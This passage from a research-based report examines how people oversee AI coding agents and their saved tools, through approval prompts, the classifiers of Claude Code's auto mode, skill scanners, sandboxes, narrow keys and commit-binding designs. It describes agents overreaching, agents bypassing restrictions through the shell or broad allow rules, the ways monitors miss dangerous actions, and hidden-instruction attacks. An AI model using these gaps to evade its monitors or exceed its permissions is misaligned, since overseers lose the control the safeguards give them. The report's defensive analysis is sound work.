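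Canaries seem especially promising for saved tools. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large canary test, and a team could run a small version on its own approval queue. Someone adds a draft skill with a known fault, such as a script that uploads the deploy key, and makes sure that approving it has no effect. This measures how well the review works, which approval rates can't do. It also makes bad drafts less rare. If one real draft in 200 deserves rejection, planting one bad draft for every 20 real ones raises the share of bad drafts about tenfold. Telling reviewers afterwards what they missed gives them the kind of feedback that may have helped in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues.

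Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted drafts instead of the faults. A team can reduce both problems by varying the faults and keeping the results out of performance reviews.

### Do fewer, better prompts restore real review?

People who defend approval prompts reply that the present ones are badly designed. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent systems in use asked people to approve actions while the agent was running. They argue that poor human participation should be improved, because only people know what they really want. They want the system to let low-risk actions through and ask only about risky ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI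 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes approving every step of a long task as impossible for people. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, and review related actions in batches.

Browser warnings about insecure websites are a precedent for approval prompts. Most people ignored the early versions, but far more heeded them after designers simplified the language, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic. This is encouraging, though some of the gain may have come from the safe default rather than better judgement. That default is also harder to apply to agents, because a browser can safely steer everyone away from a suspicious site, while an agent that declines every risky action can't deploy anything.

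*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) directly tested whether fewer prompts help. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

| How the agent got permission | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
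|---|---|---|
| The person approved every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and asked about the rest | 10.0 | 46% |
| The person set rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

Cutting the number of prompts almost in half did not help. In the second group, the model had filtered out only harmless actions, so participants should have refused seven of the ten remaining prompts. They still approved nearly half of those seven. In the third group, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved most of what the agent asked about. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

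These results count against the idea that fewer prompts are enough, but they don't settle the question for developers. Eighteen prompts are too few to wear most people out, so the study can't show what would happen if someone went from 200 prompts a day to 10. A user might also welcome many of the unrequested actions. Of the people who approved every action themselves, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which hardly shows that they failed to notice danger. Yan also assigned some late recruits directly to the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

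Presenting information to reviewers more clearly has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but they weren't meaningfully more accurate.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had secretly manipulated. Of the people who saw only a fixed notice about risks, 8.6% noticed anything odd, compared with 25% of those who got alerts that interrupted them. The alerts helped most where people could easily check the result. The rate rose from about 10% to 50% for an agent that searched the web, but only from 9% to 15% for one that handled email. Many people who got alerts or regular reminders and still missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, because they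 took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

A reviewer is most likely to catch a problem if they know what to look for and can check it quickly. The request "Approve deploy-staging?" doesn't help with either. A better request would be: "This script deletes files on the server named in STAGING_HOST, currently staging.example.com. Is that the right server?" A developer can answer that in a few seconds and would probably notice if the address belonged to the public website. But a person or program has to find the risky line before anyone can write such a request.

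## Can software do the reviewing instead?

Software can take over much of the review of single actions, where it misses far fewer dangerous commands than people who click through prompts. It is less effective at reviewing saved tools. A model that receives only the command "sh scripts/deploy.sh" has no more information about the script than a person looking at the same prompt. Programs that scan saved skills are designed mainly to detect signs of malicious authors, while an agent's own tools are more likely to contain honest mistakes. Somebody also has to notice when an automatic reviewer stops working.

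### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an approval classifier. Anthropic's *permission modes* manual page now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

Many actions never reach the classifier. The harness first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It then allows most read-only actions, and edits to files in the working directory unless their paths are on a protected list. Anthropic leaves these edits unchecked because a developer can review them later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the working directory.

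Auto mode also sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that covers every Python command, because otherwise the commands that can do the most damage would skip the check. According to Anthropic, about 48% of active command-line users had a rule that broad in June 2026.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that gives a one-word answer and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows an action, the action runs. For the small share of actions it flags, the classifier goes over the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.

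The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups such as file reads. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could be persuasive enough to cause a bad decision, or tool output, which may include hostile instructions from a web page or file. When Anthropic added both, the classifier missed more actions that went too far. It missed the fewest when it received only tool calls, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

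The classifier mainly checks whether the user authorised this particular action. "Clean up my branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. The classifier also applies limits that the user sets. If a developer writes "wait until I review before deploying", it blocks deployments until the developer lifts the restriction. But the harness doesn't store the restriction as a rule, and it can disappear when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to add a deny rule.

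After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking a person. In March, runs with nobody present stopped at that point, but now the agent continues without the blocked action.

### A script the agent has just written

When an agent writes a script and runs it in the same session, the classifier's instructions require it to evaluate what the script does, not just the command that starts it. It can do this because the tool call that created the file contains the script's full text. In the staging example, the harness would let the agent write deploy.sh without a check because that is an edit inside the project, but the classifier would check the script when the agent tried to run it.

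A month later, the new session contains the developer's request and the command "sh scripts/deploy.sh", but not the call that wrote the file. If the agent reads the script before running it, the classifier doesn't receive what the agent read. Based on Anthropic's description of the classifier's inputs, it would have to judge the script largely by its name, and "deploy" matches what the developer asked for. Its inputs also wouldn't show that STAGING_HOST now holds the address of the public website.

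Anthropic has dealt with one narrow version of this problem. The classifier blocks any command that force-deletes a folder named only through a variable if the conversation doesn't show the variable's value. The agent can then repeat the command with the actual path written out. A similar rule for server addresses would help with deploy.sh, but only if the classifier could read the script.

### How often the classifier is wrong

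Anthropic published the first results in March 2026. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, taken from sessions where the employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later. The classifier missed about nine of these, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

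In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier treated this as consent to a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In August, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It used sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for how much harm the agent had done, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3%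 of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This evidence is useful because it comes from real work, but it doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may work on riskier systems. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If a blocked attempt is enough to flag a session, the auto mode group would include more sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower its percentage.

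Other figures in the same article come from more artificial tests. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built attacks to find the classifier's weak points. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

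Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could turn the agent against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the classifier helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against the same models without it. The result for OpenAI's competing product is better evidence about automatic review. When GPT-5.6 Sol had full access, 19% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.8% when Codex's automatic reviewer was switched on.

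### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

Suppose a team's agents take 10,000 actions in a week, and ten of them are dangerous. The March error rates would lead to the following results on average:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of blocks that were justified | 1% | 17% |

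The slower stage removes about 800 false alarms but misses one more danger. That trade makes sense if people would otherwise switch the classifier off, but less sense for an agent that can delete a company's records.

Even with both stages, five out of six blocks are mistakes, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by a thousand to one. If only one action in the 10,000 were dangerous, the share of justified blocks would fall to about 2%. A false block usually leads to just one retry, though. One in 250 harmless actions is blocked, so a session would need around 5,000 harmless actions to reach the limit of 20 blocks.

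A person can also review the blocked actions much more effectively than the original 10,000, because one in six is dangerous instead of one in a thousand, and people find dangers more easily when they are less rare. Claude Code lists recently blocked actions, and users can approve one so that the agent may retry it. An operator could review 48 blocks in a week, but this wouldn't reveal the one or two dangerous actions that the classifier let through.

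These estimates assume that the team's dangerous actions resemble Anthropic's 52. The miss rate could be much higher for an agent that mostly runs scripts saved in earlier sessions.

### Running the command before judging it

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, start from the observation that the same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. "make clean && make" normally deletes old build files and creates new ones. But what "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of their examples it deletes the source code. Their system, Caper, therefore runs each shell command first and decides afterwards whether to keep the result:

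1. Caper takes a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command and records which files the command reads and changes, what it prints, and where it tries to connect.
3. It condenses the record into a short report, typically under one kilobyte.
4. A separate model receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report, and allows or blocks the command.
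5. If the model allows it, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked the agent to run "make migrate" to update a database. The command also dropped three tables. The report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approving model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update. Auto mode had let the original command through.

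Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks like this, in which a tool the user asks for also deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

| What judged the command | Tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | |
| Claude Code's auto mode, with other companies' models | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's approving model, without the report | 17.6% | 61.8% |
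| The same, with a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the approving model prevented much of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless commands. Giving it a prediction made it safer but no more accurate about harmless commands. It could distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones only when it had information about what had actually happened.

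The researchers ran auto mode with a Chinese model as the agent and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier, so the auto mode figure doesn't describe the product as people normally use it. But when they replaced the built-in classifier with Caper and kept both models, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The gap was smaller on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark with a wider range of dangers. Harm occurred in 14.8% of those tasks with auto mode, 10.0% with Caper as auto mode's classifier, and 6.7% with Caper in the researchers' own harness.

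They also tested YoloFS, a system that shows the agent a summary of its changes and lets it decide whether to undo them. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 35.3% of the 102 still ended in harm. Information about the effects therefore helped much more when a separate model judged those effects before they became permanent.

Caper would help less with deploy-staging, because the script does its damage on another computer. Without a network, rsync can't reach the server, so the script stops. The report would show the attempt to connect, but not that a real run would delete the uploaded test files. A team could connect the script to a copy of the server, but would have to keep the copy up to date. Caper's method works best for tools whose effects stay on one machine, such as scripts that convert files or update a local database.

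Unlike any review at creation, it checks every run of those tools, so it can catch a script that became harmful because something around it changed. Running and judging an allowed command typically adds less than four seconds. Its report could also give a human reviewer the plain sentence about deleted files that approval prompts usually lack.

### What a scanner can find in a saved skill

Scanners examine a skill before anyone uses it. Some search for fixed patterns, such as a command that downloads and runs code, and others ask a language model what the skill does. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six of them on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. These are some of the results:

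| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Patterns | 7% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Patterns | 85% | 50% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Patterns | 36% | 12% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Patterns and Qwen3.6 | 95% | 18% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Patterns and GPT-5.4 | 94% | 22% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Agent with GPT-5.4 | 86% | 8% |
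| skill-vetter | Agent with Qwen3.6 | 93% | 6% |
| skill-vetter | Agent with GPT-5.4 | 95% | 31% |

Language models help with reviewing skills, but a more expensive model doesn't always help more. With Qwen3.6, skill-vetter took 78 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent per skill. With GPT-5.4, it cost about 50 cents per skill and flagged five times as many harmless ones.

False alarms add up here as they do with single actions. In a library of 200 skills with one malicious one, the cheaper version of skill-vetter would flag about 13 harmless skills and probably the malicious one, which is a manageable number to check. On ClawHub, a public catalogue of skills for OpenClaw, NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the roughly 85,000 skills it checked. Few users will keep heeding a warning that appears on nearly half of them.

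Most false alarms occurred because a scanner flagged a sensitive operation without checking whether the skill needed it. One scanner blocked a telephone skill for sending an access key to the company that issued it, which is how the skill logs in. A scanner could flag deploy-staging in the same way, because it uses a key, connects to a server and restarts a program with administrator rights.

Scanners missed malicious skills for a different reason. In about three quarters of the misses by scanners that used a language model, the scanner found the malicious part but rated it as minor or dismissed it. Claude Code's classifier made a similar mistake when it identified a danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A reviewer who reads only the final verdict won't see these discarded warnings, so it may be worth reading the full report on any skill with access to something important.

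Results also depend heavily on the test. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that its scanner caught 92.6% of malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. But the researchers had generated the harmless examples themselves, and they acknowledge that real skills, which routinely run programs and use the network, would be a harder test. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners checked the same 27,111 public skills. Of these, 2,370 were flagged by at least two scanners, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

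As with Caper, evidence from running the tool makes the verdict more accurate. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, gave the same models different information about 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. From the text alone, the models missed 26 malicious skills and flagged 21 harmless ones. With records from a cautious trial run in a sandbox, they missed 17 and flagged 5. Adding results from a pattern scanner reduced the misses to 12. The researchers warn that a clean trial run doesn't prove a skill harmless, since one run may never reach the harmful step. *SkillSentry* (2026) goes further and checks whether a suspicious effect disappears when the skill is off, and whether the advertised task needs that effect.

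All these figures measure how well scanners find malicious skills, which seriously limits their relevance to agent-written tools. Yang and colleagues sorted real skills by intent and by harm, and excluded those with a legitimate purpose and harmful behaviour because the scanners don't treat them as a separate category. That category includes deploy-staging once it starts deleting a colleague's files, and the script that leaves ages and postal codes in patient records. A 93% detection rate for malicious skills is therefore no reason to expect the same rate for honest mistakes.

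The optional scanner in Hermes could plausibly catch a password that the agent copied into a script, but it cannot determine which server the developer meant.

### What generated tests can establish

Tests are better suited to honest mistakes because they compare what a tool does with what it should do. A test for the script that removes personal details might look like this:

```
def test_anonymise():
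    row = {"name": "Ada", "phone": "555", "email": "a@b.c",
           "bought": "tea"}
    assert anonymise([row]) == [{"bought": "tea"}]
```

If this test passes, the script removes those three fields and keeps the purchase. The test will still pass after someone uses the script on patient records, because whoever wrote the test was thinking of customers, as was whoever wrote the script.

Models have become better at writing tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) found critical flaws in 24 of 233 tests that older Claude models wrote for one project, and in 8 of 214 from Opus 4.6 and later. The most common critical flaw in the older group was that a test didn't properly check what it was supposed to.

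Ferris and Bonilla cite research showing that models write less accurate tests, and catch fewer bugs, when the code they work from is wrong. An operator can reduce this risk by having a separate session write the tests from a description of the task, before it sees the agent's script. The operator can also break the script on purpose to check the tests. If someone removes "email" from the list of private fields and the test still passes, the test can't catch that error.

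Many skills have no code to test, and MUSE-Autoskill (Lin et al.) can give these only a weaker check. Most public skills consist of a SKILL.md file alone, so the strongest automatic check may not apply to them.

### An operator who could not read the code

The healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla describe is a rare account of what happens when someone relies on such checks for months. Its operator let agents do nearly all the technical work and kept certain decisions for herself:

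| Stage | What the agents did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Proposed an approach | Described the feature, and approved or revised the approach |
| Building | Wrote the code, ran tests and reviewed the change in a fresh session | |
| Trying it out | Put the change on a private staging site | Used it and judged whether it worked |
| Release | | Approved each change before it went live |
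| Lessons for later sessions | Proposed them | Approved what the agents could keep |
| Difficult decisions | Models from several companies gave separate opinions | Decided |

She also had new agents audit larger parts of the system without access to the conversations in which other agents had built it. When they confirmed a problem, an agent fixed it, searched for similar ones and, where appropriate, added a test.

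The researchers compared these checks with well-known lists of security risks and with the relevant US rules on health data. Nobody had consulted these lists while building the checks, which already covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%. That is impressive for a system that grew out of one person's trial and error. But the lists are public, so the models had probably been trained on them, and "covered" means only that a check for the risk existed.

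Some backup monitors and audits failed without a warning, and one monitor disrupted the practice's operations. It classified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it automatically. The researchers regard this as the most serious of the incidents.

The case shows that a person can keep meaningful control over what goes live without reading code. It can't show that the platform was secure or that this method produced fewer faults than another would have, because there was only one operator and nothing to compare her with.

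### Who checks the checker?

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches dangerous actions that the first one misses. If one classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and a second has the same error rates but errs independently, only 3% would get past both. In the example with ten dangerous actions, the expected number of misses would fall from 1.7 to 0.3, but false blocks would rise from 40 to about 80.

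Reviewers from the same model family probably fall in between. On the healthcare platform, Claude models wrote the code, reviewed it and carried out the audits, and Ferris and Bonilla note that they may have shared blind spots. In Claude Code, the default classifier is also a Claude model. Reviewing in a fresh session helps with one cause of shared mistakes, because the reviewer hasn't followed the reasoning that led to the fault. It doesn't help with an assumption the model makes every time, such as the agent's belief, in the SkillsBench task, that a 3D scan used millimetres.

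Reviewing important tools with a model from another company seems worth the small extra cost, but both models may still miss the same faults because companies train their models on much of the same text. Even people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. An operator can measure the overlap by giving both reviewers the same set of known faults and counting those that neither finds.

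The protection also depends on what happens when a check doesn't run. If Claude Code's classifier fails to return a verdict, the harness blocks the action, so somebody will notice the failure. Hermes can run an extra scan on skills from online catalogues, but according to Nous Research, it silently skips the scan if the scanning program isn't installed. A user who has read about the scan could easily believe it was protecting them when it had never run.

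An operator who can't read code can still check for this kind of failure. For example, if the agent saved 14 skills this week and the scanner reported on only 12, two went unchecked. Once a month, the operator can also plant a test skill that the scanner should flag, to see whether it still raises an alarm. With the backup monitors, the first attempt to restore a file would have revealed the failure. A monitor also does less damage when it is wrong if it can only block an action or call a person than if it can start repairs by itself.

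## Can an operator limit a new tool without reading it?

An operator can restrict a tool's access without reading its code. A script without network access can't upload anything, no matter who wrote it or how often the agent rewrites it. Such limits prevent some of the worst accidents, but they don't help when a tool misuses access it needs. A person therefore still has to review the few actions that matter most, such as a payment or a deployment.

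### Four limits for deploy-staging

The deploy-staging script has to read the project, write to the build folder, log in to one server, copy files there and restart one program. The operator can block everything else.

A sandbox limits which files the script can reach. The operator makes the project readable and the build folder writable, and hides everything else except the deploy key. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* compares six coding agents. Codex and Cursor turned on a sandbox by default; Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot offered one as an option; and OpenCode had none. Codex and Cursor also offered to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. In a test with 11 harmful commands, Codex's sandbox interfered with the work and Codex then asked to run the command without it, so a person again had to approve or refuse the command.

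A narrow credential limits what the script can do once it has logged in. The operator creates a key that only the staging server accepts and that can write only to /srv/app. The file-copying program rsync comes with a helper, rrsync, that can restrict a key to one folder and block deletions. The restart then needs a second key. If deletions are blocked, the script fails until somebody removes its `--delete` option, and old files then accumulate on the server. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that developers often skip this work because agents are useful for their flexibility, which makes it tempting to give them broad credentials at the start.

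A network limit lets the script connect only to the staging server. It matters most for the line `npm run build`, which can run code from any package the website depends on. With the limit, a malicious package can't send the deploy key to an attacker's server. Having the agent split the script in two would be safer still, because the build could then run with no network access and no key.

The operator can also ask for declared permissions, a list of what the skill needs, which the harness then enforces. For deploy-staging, it might look like this:

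```
read:     the project folder
write:    build/
connect:  staging.example.com, port 22
use:      the staging deploy key
```

*SkillGuard* (2026) gives each skill a list of the permissions it needs, modeled on the one that Android apps carry, and checks each of the agent's tool calls against it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* similarly proposes a sandbox that confines a skill to what it has declared. But the operator shouldn't treat the list as permission, because the agent that wrote the script would probably write the list too. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends treating what a skill declares as a request and letting the system it runs on decide what to grant.

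An operator can check the list of requested permissions by experiment. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) remove one requested permission at a time and rerun the task in a sandbox that blocks it. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission. They built this to catch malicious instructions in code projects, but it would also work for an agent's own skills. It only shows what the tested task needs, so a permission for an emergency step, such as restoring a backup, would look unnecessary when tested on a routine task.

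Several faults from earlier sections show how far these limits go:

| What goes wrong | Would a limit stop it? |
|---|---|
| STAGING_HOST holds the address of the public website | Yes, the key doesn't work there |
| The agent changes the script to copy the whole home folder | Yes, the sandbox hides it |
| The script deletes a colleague's uploaded test files | Only if the key can't delete |
| The agent weakens the rule about running tests first | No |

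A review at creation would have missed the wrong address. But somebody could find the weakened rule only by reading the instructions or noticing an untested deployment.

### How one allow rule removes the limit

Many users have already given up much of this control through broad allow rules. In Claude Code, for example, the rule `Bash(python:*)` lets every command that starts with "python" run without a prompt. Python runs whatever file it receives, so the rule covers every Python program the agent writes, even though it looks like permission to use one well-known program. If a user has forbidden the delete command `rm`, the agent can still write three lines of Python that delete the same files.

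In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created at least one allow rule for shell commands by hand, according to Anthropic. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python or Node. So nearly everyone who had written a shell rule had one that in effect allowed anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

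Good rules for shell commands are hard to write, so these users aren't necessarily careless. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. Codex wrapped the edit in a longer script with error handling, then offered to stop asking for approval of `sed -i`, which would have let it edit any file this way. A rule allowing only that exact script would have been safe but useless, because the agent would never write the same script again.

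Anthropic's auto mode ignores such rules, but they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. Auto mode refuses some actions outright, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants to do one of these anyway has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. Leaving auto mode for a single upload also reactivates the old Python rule, which the user may not remember writing.

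A tool can run in a sandbox even if an allow rule lets it run without a prompt. If the operating system blocks access to the home folder, a Python program can't read that folder, whether or not a rule allows the program to run. Limits on files or network addresses are much harder to get around than limits on the wording of commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 reports of file trouble. In 77 of them, an agent used the shell to get around a restriction, and in 52, a filter checked a command's text but missed its effect.

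### Approving the deployment instead of the tool

An operator can let the agent write any tool and step in only when an action would have consequences outside the sandbox. If a team's agents change 60 tools a day but deploy five times, the team has five decisions to make instead of 60, and each concerns an event that people understand.

For deploy-staging, the harness could first do a trial run, since rsync can list what it would change without changing anything. The request might then read, "Copy 212 files to staging.example.com and delete 37, of which 36 are in /srv/app/uploads." A developer who knows no shell commands could still see that the tool would delete files from the uploads directory.

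Some products already work this way. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a system in which agent-written code runs freely until it calls a function that the developer has marked, such as one that opens an issue on GitHub. The system pauses and records the function and its exact inputs. If a person approves, the system reruns the code, using logged results for the earlier calls, and continues from where it paused.

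IBM's CUGA agent pauses earlier. It scans the code an agent has just written for calls to sensitive tools, and waits for a person before running any of it (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, 2026). This gives the person more time, but the code may not yet contain the values that matter, such as the number of records it will delete. The scan could also miss a call inside a script that the agent saved earlier. The researchers measured how many tasks the agent completed, but not how many calls the scan missed.

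GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature, groups tools by whether they read, write or delete. Administrators can set each tool to run freely, require approval or stay hidden from the agent, and can vary these settings by user role. By default, tools that read run freely and the rest require approval. If the system can't load its rules, it fails safely by giving the agent no tools. Administrators should still set the rules explicitly, because the same page also lists "Always Allow" as the default for tools without a rule.

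### Guarded Commits

A late approval helps only if the agent can't act without it and it covers what happens. Many systems guarantee neither. The agent often already has the credentials it needs to act, and the approval is a click in a separate program, so it can act without the approval. A log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't record which version of the files Alice saw.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, propose a design for actions that nobody can easily take back, such as merging code or publishing an article. A deployment would go through it as follows:

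1. The system notes which version of the approval rules is in force, and which earlier decisions are on record.
2. It checks the planned steps to make sure that every route to the deployment passes through the right kind of approval.
3. The reviewer sees a fixed set of evidence, such as the changes and test results, and approves, edits or rejects.
4. The system stores the decision and the evidence in a record that it can add to but never change. The record includes a hash of the approved files, a short code that changes if anything in them does.
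5. A small separate program, which alone holds the deploy key, compares the record with what is about to happen. If everything matches, it deploys. Otherwise it refuses.

The last step has four conditions. The steps actually taken must include the required approval. The decision must belong to the same rules and the same set of earlier decisions that the system noted at the start. The files must be the ones in the record. If the system reused an old decision or applied an automatic rule, that action must be valid and have its own new entry.

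Each of these ties prevents an ordinary mistake. Suppose Alice approves a build at 10:00. At 10:05 the agent fixes a typo, rebuilds the site and accidentally removes the login page. The hash no longer matches, so her approval doesn't cover the new build. If the files stay the same but a repeated test now fails, the system can't reuse her decision, because she relied on the earlier result. If the company decides at noon that every deployment needs a second reviewer, an approval from the morning can't count towards a deployment that begins in the afternoon.

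The design depends on keeping the key away from the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that Claude Code and Cursor can restrict files and network access but typically run shell commands with access to the user's own credentials. An agent could then deploy directly and skip the check. If the separate program ran the agent-written deploy.sh with the key, the agent could also get the key by changing the script. To prevent this, the program would have to copy the files with its own code or treat the script as part of what Alice approved.

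The evaluation used 271,035 records of past human decisions about pull requests by coding agents, machine translations for Wikipedia and suggestions from a writing assistant. The researchers asked how many reviews the system could have skipped, and how often it would then have decided differently from the person:

| Recorded decisions | Skipped by reusing identical cases | Different outcome, share of all cases | Skipped with automatic rules added | Different outcome, share of all cases |
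|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33,056 pull requests | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| 236,532 translations | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| 1,447 writing suggestions | 72.0% | 27.6% | No rule | No rule |

For code, the design saves hardly any reviewing through reuse, because almost no two changes are identical. Most of the 8.5% came from a rule that let documentation changes through. A team that copies this rule for its agents has to exclude SKILL.md, which looks like documentation but contains instructions that the agents follow.

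The translation rule shows that exemptions for small, low-risk changes can go wrong. It let short passages through if they passed automatic checks on vocabulary and structure. In about 63% of the extra cases it covered, the person had made a different decision. But the records made it easy to trace the problem to that rule.

In other tests, the check on planned steps made no errors on 999 invented plans, and the system reproduced the stored hash in all 252,386 cases with a recorded text or change. These results show that the bookkeeping works. Nobody has yet compared the design with an ordinary approval process in a working company, and the old records had no information about reviewers' credentials. The decision can also be wrong even when the record is perfect, because the system deploys exactly what Alice approves, whether or not she looked at it.

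OpenClaw already does a small part of this. According to its *exec approvals* documentation, some approvals cover one exact command in one folder, and OpenClaw also tries to tie them to a script file. If the file changes between the approval and the run, OpenClaw refuses to run it. The documentation calls this check "best-effort", and it can miss changes made elsewhere. For example, the build command in deploy.sh is defined in another file, so the agent could change what the build does without touching deploy.sh. ClosureBound, the system in *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026), addresses this by checking everything a skill depends on, directly or indirectly.

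### Reviewing all the changes at the end

A staging file system applies the same idea to the user's own files. The agent works normally, but its changes go to a separate area, and the real files stay as they were until the user accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents one, YoloFS, which Wu and colleagues compared with Caper. The agent can't accept its own changes. At the end of a session, the user sees a list of every file that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and accepts or discards all the changes at once.

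YoloFS handles reads of secrets separately because they can't be undone. When a program tries to open a file in a sensitive place, YoloFS stops it and asks the user about that file, for example "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?" The answer can apply to every later command, so the user doesn't have to guess how the agent might word them.

The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks with a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deletes source files. With YoloFS, the agent saw a summary of the changes after each command, and in eight tasks it noticed the damage and undid it. It accepted the damage in the other three. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. Claude noted the deletion and treated it as a normal part of deploying. YoloFS still held the change back, so a user could have rejected it, but no people took part in the test,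 so we don't know how many users would have rejected the change.

On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It succeeded about equally often either way. Longer jobs could produce lists too long for anyone to read. In a speed test based on work on the Linux kernel, the session ended with more than 100,000 files to accept.

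This kind of review also reveals tools that the agent writes. A skill is a set of files, so if the agent quietly saves one during a session, it appears in the list with everything else. People who don't read code can benefit too. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a similar system for office work that shows changes to a spreadsheet cell by cell and to a presentation slide by slide. But neither system can hold back what deploy.sh does on another computer, so the deployment needs its own approval.

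### Eight safeguards and who has them

Li, whose *Dynamic Agent Skills* covers research up to the end of May 2026, lists eight safeguards that a system with changing skills would need. Current products have some version of most of them:

| Safeguard | What it would do for deploy-staging | Example in a current product |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner for new skills | Look for dangerous code before first use | OpenClaw's scanner, or the optional one in Hermes |
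| Monitor for misleading descriptions | Notice if the description attracts unrelated requests | No clear example |
| Manifest | List the files, server and programs it needs | Only an experimental field in the Agent Skills standard |
| Check on each use | Judge whether this request calls for a deployment | Claude Code's approval classifier |
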